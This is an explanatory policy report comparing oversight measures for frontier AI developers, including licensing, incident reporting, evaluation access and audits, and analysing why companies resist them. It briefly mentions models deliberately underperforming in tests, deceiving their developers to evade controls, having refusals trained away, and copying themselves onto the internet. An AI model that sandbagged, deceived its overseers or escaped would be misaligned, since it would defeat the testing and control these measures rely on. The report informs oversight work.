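# Resistance to frontier AI oversight: licensing, incident reporting and evaluation access

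## The main oversight measures and what each requires

Oversight of frontier AI means the laws, agreements and official powers through which governments and outside experts watch, test or restrain the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Measures range from requiring a developer to publish a safety policy to requiring official permission before a model goes on sale. Governments have proposed or adopted many of them since 2023, and developers have welcomed some and resisted others. A measure's name is a poor guide to the burden it puts on a developer, so a comparison has to start with who acts under it, when, who sees the result and who can stop a release.

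### Frontier models and their developers

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Lawmakers need a threshold that companies can check, and they have mostly based it on computing power. California's disclosure law, *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, including those used for later fine-tuning. The law places its heaviest duties on any "large frontier developer", a company that trains such models and had more than $500 million in revenue the year before.

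Few companies cross both thresholds. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI among the firms that a federal draft with the same revenue threshold would cover. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) also uses a count of roughly five companies.

The compute threshold will become less selective. Only a handful of models exceed it today, according to *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, a briefing by the law firm Crowell & Moring, but analysts project about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Most of those will presumably be well behind the best models of their day. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside scrutiny of AI companies, instead defines the frontier by capability,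 including any general-purpose system whose performance is no more than a year behind the best. That definition adjusts as models improve, but a developer may not know before training whether its model will qualify. California's legislators told the state's Department of Technology to consider this problem in its annual review of the law's definitions.

### What each measure takes from a developer

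The least demanding measure is to require developers to publish a safety framework, their own account of how they assess and limit severe risks. In California, a large developer must explain how it decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe (more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident) and what safeguards it then applies. It must also explain how it protects the model's weights, the numerical parameters needed to copy it, and post a report on each new model at or before release. These documents are public, though the company may black out trade secrets and security details if it describes its reasons. Officials don't approve the documents and can't delay a release over their contents, but a company that breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

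Policymakers agree most on safety frameworks. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, compared nine schemes, including six state bills, the European Union's code of practice and a proposal from Anthropic. All nine called for a published safety framework, risk assessment and risk mitigation.

Incident reporting requires a developer to tell an authority about a serious failure within a set time. California allows 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's deadline is 72 hours, according to CSIS. California defines a reportable incident narrowly. The definition covers tampering with or theft of weights that results in death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized, and loss of control that kills or injures someone. On the plain wording, a developer need not report a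 theft of weights that has not yet hurt anyone. The only reportable event that does not require harm is a model deceiving its own developer, outside a test, to get around controls in a way that clearly raises catastrophic risk.

The report needs only a date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short plain statement, and whether the company was using the model internally. It goes to the state's Office of Emergency Services and is exempt from public records law. The public gets anonymized, aggregated information once a year, starting in 2027. Finding out what happened is harder. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) describes the typical outside regulator as arriving after the event and seeing only a system's inputs, outputs and visible behavior, and treats any deeper access as dependent on the cooperation of whoever holds the model.

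Under pre-release reporting, a developer tells government officials about a model, its risks or its test results before releasing it. President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 included a duty of this kind. California has a similar duty, which requires large developers to send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from *internal* use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets. Because companies often use a model themselves before they sell it, officials may learn of risks from a system that the public has never heard of. But the California duty entitles officials only to a summary and does not let them run the model or block its release.

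Evaluation access lets a government body or an independent organization test a model on agreed terms for depth, timing and publication. The main government testers are the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the Commerce Department, and the UK AI Security Institute; private testers include METR and Apollo Research. By June 2026 CAISI had agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test models before release. Participation in the US government's wider access scheme of that month was voluntary. Under a voluntary agreement, the developer decides how to respond to unfavorable results. Brundage and colleagues point out that the terms of evaluations are usually in confidential contracts, which regulators and the public rarely see.

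A compliance audit is an outside check that a developer follows its own published safety rules and the law. Under an act Illinois passed in 2026, large developers must hire an independent auditor every year from 2028 to examine their internal controls and their compliance with the act, according to the law firm Skadden's briefing *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The auditor must receive all materials reasonably necessary for the work. These include unredacted versions of documents published only in part, according to Wilson Sonsini, another law firm. The auditor's payment cannot depend on the result. The developer then publishes a summary and a redacted report, and sends both to state officials. The yearly audit does not delay any particular release.

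If an auditor only checks whether a developer follows its own safety framework, a developer that sets a lax threshold and keeps to it should pass, even if the auditor finds its model alarming. This is a practical worry, since Brundage and colleagues observe that companies' frameworks often set a very high bar for unacceptable risk and describe the effectiveness of safeguards vaguely.

In an independent evaluation, outside experts judge how dangerous a model is, whatever the developer's own rules say. California's law does not require one; it only requires large developers to disclose how far outside evaluators took part in assessing a new model. Evaluation access only lets testers examine the model, and the company can still shape their questions, their timetable and what they publish. A law that requires an independent evaluation removes some of that control, and how much depends on who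 picks the evaluator. The developer may still release the model after an unfavorable finding unless the law makes release depend on the result, which would bring the measure close to licensing.

Emergency powers let an official halt a model or its development. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill of July 2026, would allow the commerce secretary to suspend or restrict a company's AI development over an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Such a power requires almost nothing of a developer until an official uses it, when the company loses all say in the decision. The AI Kill Switch Act, also introduced that month, would instead require developers to maintain a means of suspending their systems. This is an engineering obligation and does not by itself settle who may order a shutdown.

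Licensing requires officials to approve a release before it happens, whereas every other measure lets a release go ahead unless somebody intervenes. The United States regulates medicines this way, and Brundage and colleagues trace mandatory approval to a 1937 disaster in which a drug, sulfanilamide, killed more than 100 people. In AI bills, "license" does not always refer to approval of a model. The FRONTIER Act would have a Commerce Department official license the independent organizations that assess AI companies, not the models themselves.

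How much a license requires in practice depends on the licensing office's capacity. The Institute for Security and Technology argues that a release gate run through CAISI would constrain developers only as far as the agency's capacity allowed, because its staff would have to keep pace with every frontier release. In aviation, for example, the US regulator kept the formal power to certify the Boeing 737 MAX but delegated so much of the work that Boeing self-certified 96% of the aircraft's parts. Two of the aircraft later crashed, killing 346 people.

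Governments can also impose de facto licensing, which controls releases through pressure or powers meant for other purposes instead of a licensing statute. In June 2026, for example, a US export-control directive barred non-US citizens from accessing two Anthropic models.

### How far evaluation access can go

"Evaluation access" covers the widest range of demands. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) divides it into access to the model, information about the model, and time.

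With black-box access, testers send queries and read the answers. They can find obvious dangers, but no sample of questions covers everything a user might ask. Grey-box access adds some information about the model's internals, such as the probabilities it assigns to each possible next word, which lets testers estimate how often a behavior occurs from fewer samples. It can also include fine-tuning, which is further training on the testers' own data and helps show what the model could do if someone trained away its refusals. White-box access lets testers examine the model's internal computations for capabilities that never appear in its answers and for signs that it is deliberately underperforming.

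Each step also gives evaluators information that could hurt the company if it leaked. Word probabilities can reveal a model's size and design, fine-tuning experiments can produce ways to bypass its safeguards, and white-box access could help a thief reconstruct parts of the model. Charnock and colleagues think technical controls and practices from other industries can likely contain these risks. That seems reasonable for grey-box testing through a controlled interface, and companies have already allowed parts of it. There is less evidence for white-box testing. As of January 2026, no outside evaluator had piloted it on a closed commercial model, and trials of secure testing environments had used only small systems that were not in commercial use.

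They go on to define three access levels:

- AL1 combines black-box access with minimal information, such as the model's standing instructions and a list of its safeguards.
- AL2 adds grey-box access and detailed descriptions of the company's own tests.
- AL3 adds white-box access, full internal test reports and a breakdown of the training data.

AL1, the lowest level, assumes at least 20 business days for testing, which the EU code of practice treats as appropriate for most evaluations. Outside testers of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both released in 2025, had about a week, which is too short even for AL1. Longer testing can delay a release, and the developer may keep changing the model until the tested version no longer matches the one it sells.

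In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage and colleagues propose much broader audits that examine whole companies. They grade audits on four "AI Assurance Levels", according to how much confidence the results deserve. At the lowest level, a small team spends a few weeks to a few months on one system, queries several versions of it, and takes the company's statements largely at face value. At the next level, the work lasts months. Auditors interview staff, read internal safety arguments and rerun some of the company's tests, which lets them catch negligence and cherry-picked results but not a determined cover-up.

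The third level requires years of involvement, white-box access to every model and authority to examine any decision. At the fourth, which is modelled on arms control, several independent teams monitor continuously, inspect facilities without warning and check the hardware for tampering, so that they would detect even deliberate deception. The group estimates that an engagement at the first level would cost $300,000–$600,000 and that the top two levels would each cost several million dollars a year, but it calls these figures very uncertain. In January 2026 it considered the third level very difficult at best and the fourth infeasible.

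Papers define black-box and grey-box access differently. Charnock and colleagues count seeing a model's written reasoning as black-box access, while Brundage and colleagues count it as gray-box, although the two papers appeared in the same month and share two authors. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* uses grey-box to mean access to the logs and settings of a deployed product, with no view inside the model. A law that promised regulators "grey-box access" without defining it would leave open what they could inspect.

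### Intrusiveness and visibility

An oversight measure's intrusiveness is easy to confuse with its visibility. Intrusiveness is how far the measure reaches into a developer's information, systems, timetable and decisions. Visibility is how much the press and public can see of the measure being debated and applied.

How intrusive a measure is often doesn't match how much of it the public can see. OpenAI and Anthropic have let CAISI and the UK institute test several versions of the filters that screen dangerous requests, and have handed over design details and known weaknesses. This access is intrusive, but the public saw almost none of the work. Anyone can read a published safety framework, but the company writes it, chooses the thresholds and may redact the sensitive parts. Regulators can also see material that the public can't. California's officials receive the summaries on internal use,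 but the state's records law keeps them from everyone else.

The table describes each measure in its usual form. A particular law can differ from it on any point, and many bills combine several measures. For example, Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the FRONTIER Act would combine its emergency power with published information, risk plans, incident reports and outside review.

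| Measure | Information given up | Access given up | Delay to release | Publicity | Who controls release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | Company's own account, with redactions | None | None beyond drafting | High | Developer |
| Incident reporting | Short account of a serious failure | None at first | None | Low; aggregate figures may appear | Developer |
| Reporting before release | Risk assessments or test results | None | Little, unless there is a waiting period | Low | Developer |
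| Evaluation access | From basic instructions to training data | From queries to model internals | Days to months | Usually low; set by contract | Developer, if voluntary |
| Compliance audit | Unredacted records and internal controls | Company files; the model only if needed | None if yearly | Moderate; redacted report | Developer |
| Independent evaluation | Evidence on dangers and safeguards | Usually the model, sometimes in depth | Weeks or months if due before release | Varies with the right to publish | Developer, unless the law ties release to the result |
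| Emergency powers | Little until officials act | Little until officials act | None, then open-ended | High once used | Government, in an emergency |
| Licensing | Whatever the application requires | Whatever the regulator requires | Until approval | High for the decision, often low for the file | Government |

The last column does not increase consistently with the others. A long audit at the higher assurance levels could draw on more of a company's files than a minimal licensing process would, and still leave the company in full control of the release date. A regulator with a small staff and a veto may learn very little about a model but still be able to keep it off the market.

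## Why a measure might be resisted, and how resistance is measured

A developer may resist different measures depending on whether it most wants to protect its revenue, release schedule, secrets or lead over rivals. Economists and political scientists have offered several explanations of why businesses oppose regulation, and these lead to different expectations about which companies will fight which AI measures.

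### Cost, delay and the final say

The simplest explanation for resistance is money. Suppose a new model adds $8 million a day to a developer's revenue and officials hold it for 45 days before release. Suppose also that a yearly audit costs $5 million and that the company files ten incident reports a year, each taking 200 staff hours at $150 an hour. These figures are illustrative, not estimates for any company.

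| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 45-day hold | 45 × $8 million | $360 million of revenue deferred |
| Yearly audit | One fee | $5 million |
| Ten incident reports | 10 × 200 hours × $150 | $300,000 |

The hold defers 72 times as much money as the audit costs, but deferred revenue isn't necessarily lost. If the developer sells the model for a year either way, it receives that year's $2.92 billion 45 days late. With a cost of capital of 10% a year, the delay costs it about $36 million. If the model's successor still arrives on its original date, the delayed model has 45 fewer days on sale, and the developer loses the $360 million, less what it would have spent running the model.

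The sum also omits a developer's biggest worry, that a rival will release first and keep the customers. A hold on all competitors equally would do less damage than a hold on one company. The sum also leaves out the chance that officials refuse approval, the lawsuits that an incident report might prompt, and the value to everyone else of preventing an accident. It could also be too high, because some of the 45 days might overlap with tests the developer would have run anyway.

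Published estimates of compliance costs mostly cover ordinary AI systems. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (Marino and Lane, 2026) cites figures for the European Union's AI Act of up to €400,000 for some types of system, and up to 17% of a system's total cost. A €400,000 expense would matter to a startup but hardly to a company with more than $500 million in revenue. If resistance depends on cost, the largest developers would be expected to tolerate reporting duties but oppose any measure that includes a waiting period.

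A developer may also care about who decides whether a model is released, regardless of how much a measure costs. A 45-day hold ends on a known date, but a regulator that can refuse approval could keep a model off the market indefinitely. Companies that mainly want the final say would be expected to fight licensing and emergency powers hardest, even if officials promise quick answers and rarely refuse. They would be expected to accept deep testing as long as the results are only advisory. If the license were quick and the tests were expensive, a company that cared only about cost would accept the license and fight the tests.

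### Who pays and who gains

The political scientist James Q. Wilson looked at how a policy distributes its costs and benefits. Wilson (1980), in *The Politics of Regulation*, built on studies of US agencies that he had sent his students to carry out, partly to test the theory that industries capture their regulators. DeLong (1982), in *Models of Regulation*, a review of the book, sets out the four types of politics that Wilson identified:

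- Majoritarian politics, when costs and benefits are both widespread.
- Interest-group politics, when both fall on narrow groups.
- Client politics, when a narrow group benefits and the public pays.
- Entrepreneurial politics, when a narrow group pays and the public benefits.

Frontier AI oversight looks like the entrepreneurial type, because about five companies would pay for it and everybody else would become slightly safer. The companies have a strong reason to organize, while few citizens gain enough to give the issue much of their time, so a law generally needs a politician or campaigner to take up the cause.

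This predicts opposition to every measure that binds frontier developers, but it does not by itself explain why they would fight one measure harder than another. Who gains and who loses can, however, differ between measures. A law that requires yearly audits creates paying work for auditors, who then have their own reason to lobby. A license that keeps out new competitors would benefit established companies, which brings it closer to client politics.

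The legal scholar Peter Schuck objected that often nobody knows in advance how the costs and benefits will fall, an objection DeLong calls crucial. This is a serious problem for AI, because people who expect catastrophes and people who don't will disagree about whether a measure has any large benefit.

George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago, expected established companies to welcome some regulation. *The theory of economic regulation* (Stigler, 1971) argued that industries usually obtain regulation for their own benefit, and that any industry with enough political power will try to control entry. A cash subsidy would attract new firms seeking a share, whereas a restriction on entry keeps them out. Stigler noted that the US airline regulator had not admitted a new trunk airline since its creation in 1938, and that federal bank insurers had reduced the rate of new bank openings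 by 60%. In trucking, the number of licensed carriers kept falling while the freight they carried grew immensely, despite more than 5,000 applications for new certificates each year.

Applied to AI, the theory predicts that the companies with the best models will favor licensing, while startups, their investors and developers of freely downloadable models will oppose it. It also predicts that market leaders will have little objection to any duty with a high fixed cost, since small rivals would find it harder to pay.

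Stigler thought regulation had drawbacks even for the industry that obtained it. Small firms gain more influence in politics than they have in the market. Official procedure takes time and money. He cites a finding that the regulator's administrative costs, including delay, made gas sold across state lines 5 to 6% more expensive than gas sold within a state. Outsiders also get a say in business decisions, as railroads discovered when they tried to close unprofitable lines. An AI company might therefore welcome fewer competitors but still reject a licensing office that could overrule it.

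Some evidence from this industry also counts against the theory. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a paper critical of centralized AI regulation, observes that technology companies have rarely lobbied for barriers of this kind in recent decades, though large ones have often exploited existing rules. When a market leader does call for licensing, its motive is hard to identify, because it may want to exclude rivals, but a company that believed its own warnings about AI would also call for licensing.

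### How much the public notices

Whether an objection succeeds may depend on whether voters are paying attention. Businesses have less influence over the rules on an issue when the public is more interested in it, according to *Business Power and Democratic Politics* (Culpepper, 2010), the final chapter of a book on corporate takeover rules in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. Few voters follow takeover law, and in all four countries managers of large firms got the rules they preferred, often against substantial political opposition. *Quiet politics* (2011), a summary of the book, attributes the managers' success to their lobbying capacity and to legislators' and reporters' deference to their expertise.

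One of the book's examples is a 1997 Dutch committee on corporate governance. A former chief executive chaired it, and companies and investors had seats but unions did not. It made forty voluntary recommendations, which companies essentially ignored. Managers kept their defenses against hostile takeovers, which was what they most wanted. Such advantages largely disappear when a scandal like the collapse of Enron gets the public interested.

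Culpepper's theory is about who wins, and doesn't directly predict how strongly companies object. For AI, it suggests that companies will get their way on details such as the definition of a reportable incident or the right to redact a document, and lose more often over proposals that voters can easily understand, such as a license or a shutdown power. Companies might dislike a reporting rule just as much as a license, but get it changed in a drafting meeting without a public dispute. The public record would then make the reporting rule look far more welcome than it was.

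A later article, *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times* (Culpepper, 2021), complicates this by finding that populist politics had made business lobbying noisier and business less united. Individual companies, especially technology giants, were eclipsing trade associations, and governments could play firms off against each other. When large British banks realized after the financial crisis that the government would impose structural reforms, each began to fight for its own interests. A prominent AI bill might divide developers in the same way, particularly if it hurt some business models more than others.

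### Unpredictable officials and company secrets

A company can plan around a strict rule more easily than around an official whose decision it can't foresee. In a passage quoted by DeLong, Wilson wrote that some US agencies worked under statutes so vague that they gave them little more than "a general hunting license". Officials also have reasons to be cautious. For a drug regulator, approving another thalidomide, the sedative that caused severe birth defects, would be a catastrophe. Patients who die while a useful drug awaits approval don't count against the regulator in the same way.

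An official who licensed AI models would face similar incentives. The public would hear about an approved model that helped to cause a disaster, but few people would know what a delayed model might have achieved. If companies fear this discretion, they would likely fight vague standards such as "unreasonable risk" harder than a fixed 72-hour reporting deadline, which leaves an official little to decide. De facto licensing would likely worry them even more than a licensing statute, because a statute would at least give criteria and probably a right of appeal.

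Companies that mainly want to protect secrets would probably rank the measures differently. They would probably resist white-box testing or an audit of unredacted files more than a license that requires only a short application, and a published report more than a confidential one to officials. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman describe a similar problem in arms control, where inspections that can catch cheating can also expose a state's weaknesses.

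Comments on a draft of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) show signs of this concern. Some commenters wanted more disclosures kept from the public, for instance through redaction, and some stressed the drawbacks of transparency. But a request for redaction is ambiguous, because a company might make it to protect model weights from theft, to keep a training method from competitors, or to hide a bad test result.

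### Measures that would work badly

Companies may also oppose a measure because it really would fail. A group at Stanford, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, assessed four proposals for US law: disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing. For each they asked whether the measure fits the harm it targets and whether it conflicts with other goals. They also asked whether the technology to comply exists, and whether any agency has the capacity to enforce it. They found problems with all four:

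- Disclosure laws may demand information that nobody can collect, and agencies need technical expertise to check what they receive.
- Registration criteria may not track risk, and developers may evade them.
- Licensing needs standards that hold across all of a model's uses, which are hard to define, and it may protect established companies from competition.
- Auditing needs uniform criteria and auditors who are independent of the companies they examine. It can be effective, but it is expensive.

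Their main example of a bad fit is restricting language models to prevent bioweapons. They doubted how much the models added to material already online, and showed that Wikipedia offered pointers substantially similar to those in a widely reported chatbot experiment. If the gaps are in laboratory safety, restricting models would leave them open. The comparison used 2023 models, which were far weaker than today's, so it can't show how dangerous current models are. But regulators still have to ask how much a model adds to what an attacker could do without it.

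Guha and colleagues did favor some oversight. They recommended adverse-event reporting, so that the government could learn about emerging risks, and supervision of outside auditors, but warned against a new super-agency for AI. They deliberately set aside political feasibility, so the essay gives reasons a measure *deserves* opposition and doesn't try to show why companies oppose it.

Companies have an incentive to present a commercial objection as a practical one, so it helps to look at who else objects. If a measure has a real defect, academics and civil society groups with no revenue at stake should be able to see it too, and the objection should fade once legislators fix it. Commenters on *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* pointed to an immature market for third-party evaluation, a lack of standards for it, and practical hurdles to a statewide incident database. Outsiders can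 check specific complaints like these much more easily than a complaint that a bill would "stifle innovation".

### Telling the explanations apart

Whether companies resist because of cost, control, discretion or poor design, we would expect them to oppose licensing most and incident reporting little. Finding that they resist licensing most would therefore not show which explanation is right. Their response to amendments is more informative. If legislators remove the feature that a company supposedly fears and the company objects as strongly as before, it probably had another reason.

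| Explanation | Change that should reduce opposition | Finding that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Cost and delay | A shorter hold, or one that overlaps with the developer's own tests | Fierce opposition to a cheap measure with no delay |
| Loss of control | Advice in place of a veto | Companies accept a veto but fight advisory tests |
| Concentrated costs | Public funding for tests and audits | Developers back a costly rule that gives them nothing in return |
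| Entry barriers | An exemption for small firms, which should win over startups | Market leaders oppose licensing as strongly as startups do |
| Quiet politics | None; the theory is about who wins | Companies win as often on prominent bills as on obscure ones |
| Official discretion | Written criteria, deadlines and appeals | Vague and precise rules meet equal opposition |
| Exposure of secrets | Confidential filing and secure testing | Fierce opposition to a measure that reveals nothing new |
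| Poor design | Repair of the specific defect | Only companies that would have to comply see a defect |

These tests are rough, because one amendment often changes several things at once. For example, replacing an official's veto with an advisory role also removes the delay and most of the official's discretion. Several explanations may also be true together, and Wilson thought a single explanation of regulatory politics would be no more useful than a single explanation of disease.

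### What counts as evidence of resistance

Companies reveal their positions in letters, testimony, requested amendments, lobbying records, lawsuits and refusals to sign voluntary agreements. Letters and testimony are the easiest to find and usually give reasons, but they commit a company to very little. An executive can call for licensing in general and then find fault with every bill that would create it, so general support for a law is weak evidence that a company would support a specific bill.

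A company can sign a commitment and do little to carry it out. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored how far 16 companies had carried out their commitments to the Biden administration. Overall scores ranged from 13.3% to 83.3%. The average was 64% for public reporting, but only 34% for helping outsiders to find and report problems. Half of the companies scored zero on that second commitment, while Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI received full marks. A low score might partly reflect work that a company had done but not disclosed, but the gap between the two averages suggests that signing was a weak predictor of how much outside scrutiny a company would arrange.

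Requested amendments are better evidence because they show which clause a company objects to. They still need interpretation, since a narrower definition can fix a flaw in a bill or leave it with little effect. The public record is also selective, because sponsors often consult companies before filing a bill and drop what seems unlikely to pass. A mild public response to the filed version may follow fierce private objections to an earlier draft, and the strictest proposals may never appear in the record.

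Lawsuits and refusals to sign are stronger signals of resistance, because a company has to pay more in legal fees or lose more official goodwill. But a company can challenge a law in court only after it exists, and its lawyers will choose the argument most likely to win, which may have little to do with its main complaint. A company can refuse to sign only where signing is optional, and it may do so because of a single clause in a long document.

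Lobbying records show effort better than opinion. In the United States, the number of lobbyists working on AI rose by 120% between 2022 and 2023, and industry hired 85% of them, according to the advocacy group Public Citizen. But a lobbyist registered to work on AI may support or oppose a given clause, or may be working on copyright. Donation records have a further weakness because they do not capture legislators' deference to managers. *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (Culpepper, 2011) traces managers' influence to that deference and to lobbying capacity, rather than to campaign donations.

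### Studies of corporate influence

Much of what companies do to shape policy is private, so one way to study it is to interview people who have observed it. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues conducted 17 interviews of 40 to 60 minutes each in January and February 2024. They spoke to two current or former congressional staffers, five academics and researchers, and people from ten civil society organizations (six US, three EU and one British). They did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. They showed each interviewee a table of possible methods of influence and asked which mattered most in AI policy.

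| Method of influence | Interviews that identified it, of 17 |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda | 15 |
| Advocacy, such as lobbying and private meetings | 13 |
| Influence through academia | 10 |
| Managing what information officials receive | 9 |
| Social or intellectual status | 7 |
| Influence through the media | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | 4 |

Most interviewees did not think that companies had already captured US AI policy. They more often feared that industry influence would produce weak rules or none, and only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors. One of these said that developers weren't seeking barriers to entry because they had yet to commercialize their products, which is now out of date. Another thought that regulatory barriers were irrelevant next to the cost of billion-dollar training runs, an argument that holds up better. Both arguments count against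 Stigler's theory. In support of the theory, a former congressional staffer described companies that want their existing practices written into law, so that their rivals have to spend money to comply and they don't.

The study also shows why trade associations' positions are difficult to interpret. A congressional staffer said the associations generally lobbied against any regulation of general-purpose AI, and European interviewees thought larger companies might have more control over what the associations said. A company can stay silent, or even sound supportive, while its association opposes a bill. Researchers will exaggerate the opposition if they treat the association's letter as the view of every member, but will miss some of it if they ignore the letter.

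Wei and colleagues report that many companies which support regulation in public are much less supportive in private. This claim is important for studying resistance, but they base it on two press reports, not a count from their interviews. Their sample was small and included people chosen partly because they were easy to reach. The interviews are a useful record of how industry influence looked to outsiders in early 2024, when neither the United States, the United Kingdom nor the EU was enforcing a law on general-purpose AI, but they don't measure opposition to particular measures.

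One of the larger studies since then, *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026), analyzed 2,664 public comments on 40 sets of US federal proposals and requests for information about AI. Businesses cited less evidence than other commenters in comments of the same length. Civil society organizations cited every type of evidence at two to three times the business rate. This counts slightly against companies that say they object because a measure would work badly, since such a claim ought to come with evidence. But a company may be drawing on operating experience that it can't cite a paper for, and the researchers recorded which sources a comment cited but not whether it supported or opposed the proposal.

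Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, instead coded tactics. They read 100 news articles published around four events: the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act and the global AI summits in the United Kingdom, South Korea and France. They found 249 cases that fit known patterns of corporate capture. Narratives such as "regulation stifles innovation" were among the most common. News reports about major events will tend to miss the quiet drafting work that Culpepper considers most effective.

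Tran and colleagues cite work by Jonas Tallberg, Magnus Lundgren and Johannes Geith (2024) that directly coded what companies and other non-state actors wanted from EU regulation. Neither the count of citations nor the count of tactics separates licensing from audits or incident reports, so comparing those measures requires looking at the bills themselves and at what each company asked legislators to change.

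## 2023 to January 2025: licensing proposed, reporting and voluntary testing adopted

In 2023 OpenAI and Microsoft asked Congress to require a license for the most capable AI models, including their own, but Congress did not do so. By the end of 2024 the US instead had a reporting requirement under an executive order and voluntary testing agreements with two companies. Britain had a testing institute with no legal power to demand access to models.

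### What each proposal would have licensed

At a Senate Judiciary subcommittee hearing on May 16, 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed creating an agency to license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities", with the power to revoke those licenses. The agency's standards would cover dangerous capabilities, such as a model's ability to copy itself and escape onto the internet, according to Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI*. Altman was vaguer in his written testimony, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023), where he asked the government to consider "licensing or registration requirements". Registration is much weaker than licensing because a company usually only has to file a form, whereas an official can refuse a license.

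Senators Richard Durbin, Lindsey Graham, Peter Welch and Cory Booker supported a federal AI agency at the hearing, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Another witness, the psychologist and entrepreneur Gary Marcus, wanted a safety review like the Food and Drug Administration's before anyone could widely deploy a system like ChatGPT. IBM's witness, Christina Montgomery, disagreed and recommended "precision regulation", which governs the use of AI in fields such as hiring and medicine, not the underlying model (Montgomery, 2023).

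A week later Microsoft endorsed Altman's call in *Governing AI: A Blueprint for the Future* and went further, with three kinds of license:

- A license to develop or deploy a "highly capable" model. The developer would tell the regulator before a large training run, assess the model for dangerous capabilities, and have inside and outside experts test it before release.
- A license for the data centers that test or run such models, with conditions on cybersecurity and physical security.
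- A license for the computing infrastructure behind any AI system that controls critical services such as the electricity grid.

Microsoft sells cloud computing, so the data-center license would have covered its own business as well as its competitors'. Microsoft suggested starting with a compute threshold, which it called imperfect, and moving to one based on capabilities.

Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) made the most detailed argument that July, in *Frontier AI Regulation*. The 24 authors included employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, though according to a note, listed authors do not necessarily endorse every claim. They proposed three "building blocks": a process for writing safety standards, registration and reporting so that regulators can see what developers are doing, and ways to make developers comply. Licensing was the strictest option for compliance, after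 voluntary certification and a supervisor with the power to fine.

Anderljung and colleagues discussed licensing as an option without calling for it outright. Under the version they described, a developer would need a license to deploy a frontier model widely and would have to show that it met the standards to get one. They also considered requiring a license to develop a model, since thieves can steal a model before release and companies often use new models internally first. They cited as precedents the special certificates that experimental aircraft need in the United States and the federal registration of laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens. They thought that licensing the models of 2023 could burden developers out of proportion to the risk, but that licensing might become warranted if later models could pose severe enough risks to public safety.

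In September the subcommittee's leaders, Democrat Richard Blumenthal and Republican Josh Hawley, published a short framework for a law. The text from the Office of Senator Blumenthal is ambiguous about licensing. Its heading refers to a licensing regime, but the sentence underneath only requires companies to "register with an independent oversight body". They would have to maintain programs for risk management, testing before deployment, data governance and incident reporting. Under this wording the license seems to cover the company rather than each model, so a company could presumably keep releasing models as long as it maintained these programs. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that supported the framework, took it to mean in *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework* that a company would have to apply for and receive a license when developing a model like GPT-4.

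| Proposal (2023) | What would need a license | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| Altman, May | Any "effort" above a capability threshold | The threshold, and whether registration would be enough |
| Microsoft, May | Developing or deploying highly capable models; their data centers; infrastructure for AI that runs critical services | The threshold |
| Anderljung and colleagues, July | As an option, wide deployment of a frontier model, and possibly its development | Whether to license at all, the standards and the agency |
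| Blumenthal and Hawley, September | Companies making models like GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition | Whether officials would approve each model |

### Who objected, and why

Opponents most often complained that licenses would protect the companies asking for them. IBM said a licensing regime would be "a serious blow to open innovation" and risked regulatory capture. In a fuller version of its statement, published by IT-Online, IBM predicted that licensing would raise costs and give a few firms more market power. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who had led AI research at Google and Baidu, called licensing a "massively, colossally dumb idea" in an interview quoted by SiliconANGLE (2023). He accused large technology companies of spreading fears of extinction to avoid competing with free models.

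Many of these critics also had a commercial interest. IBM had long backed open software, and Martin Casado, who warned senators about regulatory capture, was a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that funds startups. But academics with no product to protect shared the worry about competition. *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023), a Stanford HAI policy brief by Guha and colleagues, raised this concern and added that licensing could impede useful safety research.

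Tom Wheeler chaired the Federal Communications Commission, which oversees more than three million licenses to use the airwaves, from 2013 to 2017. In Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (2024), he wrote that broadcasters originally accepted duties to promote diverse voices and fairness in return for their licenses. The industry then got those duties weakened or removed but kept the licenses. Wheeler wanted to keep the agency and the standards from Sam Altman's licensing proposal, apply the standards to everyone, and drop the license.

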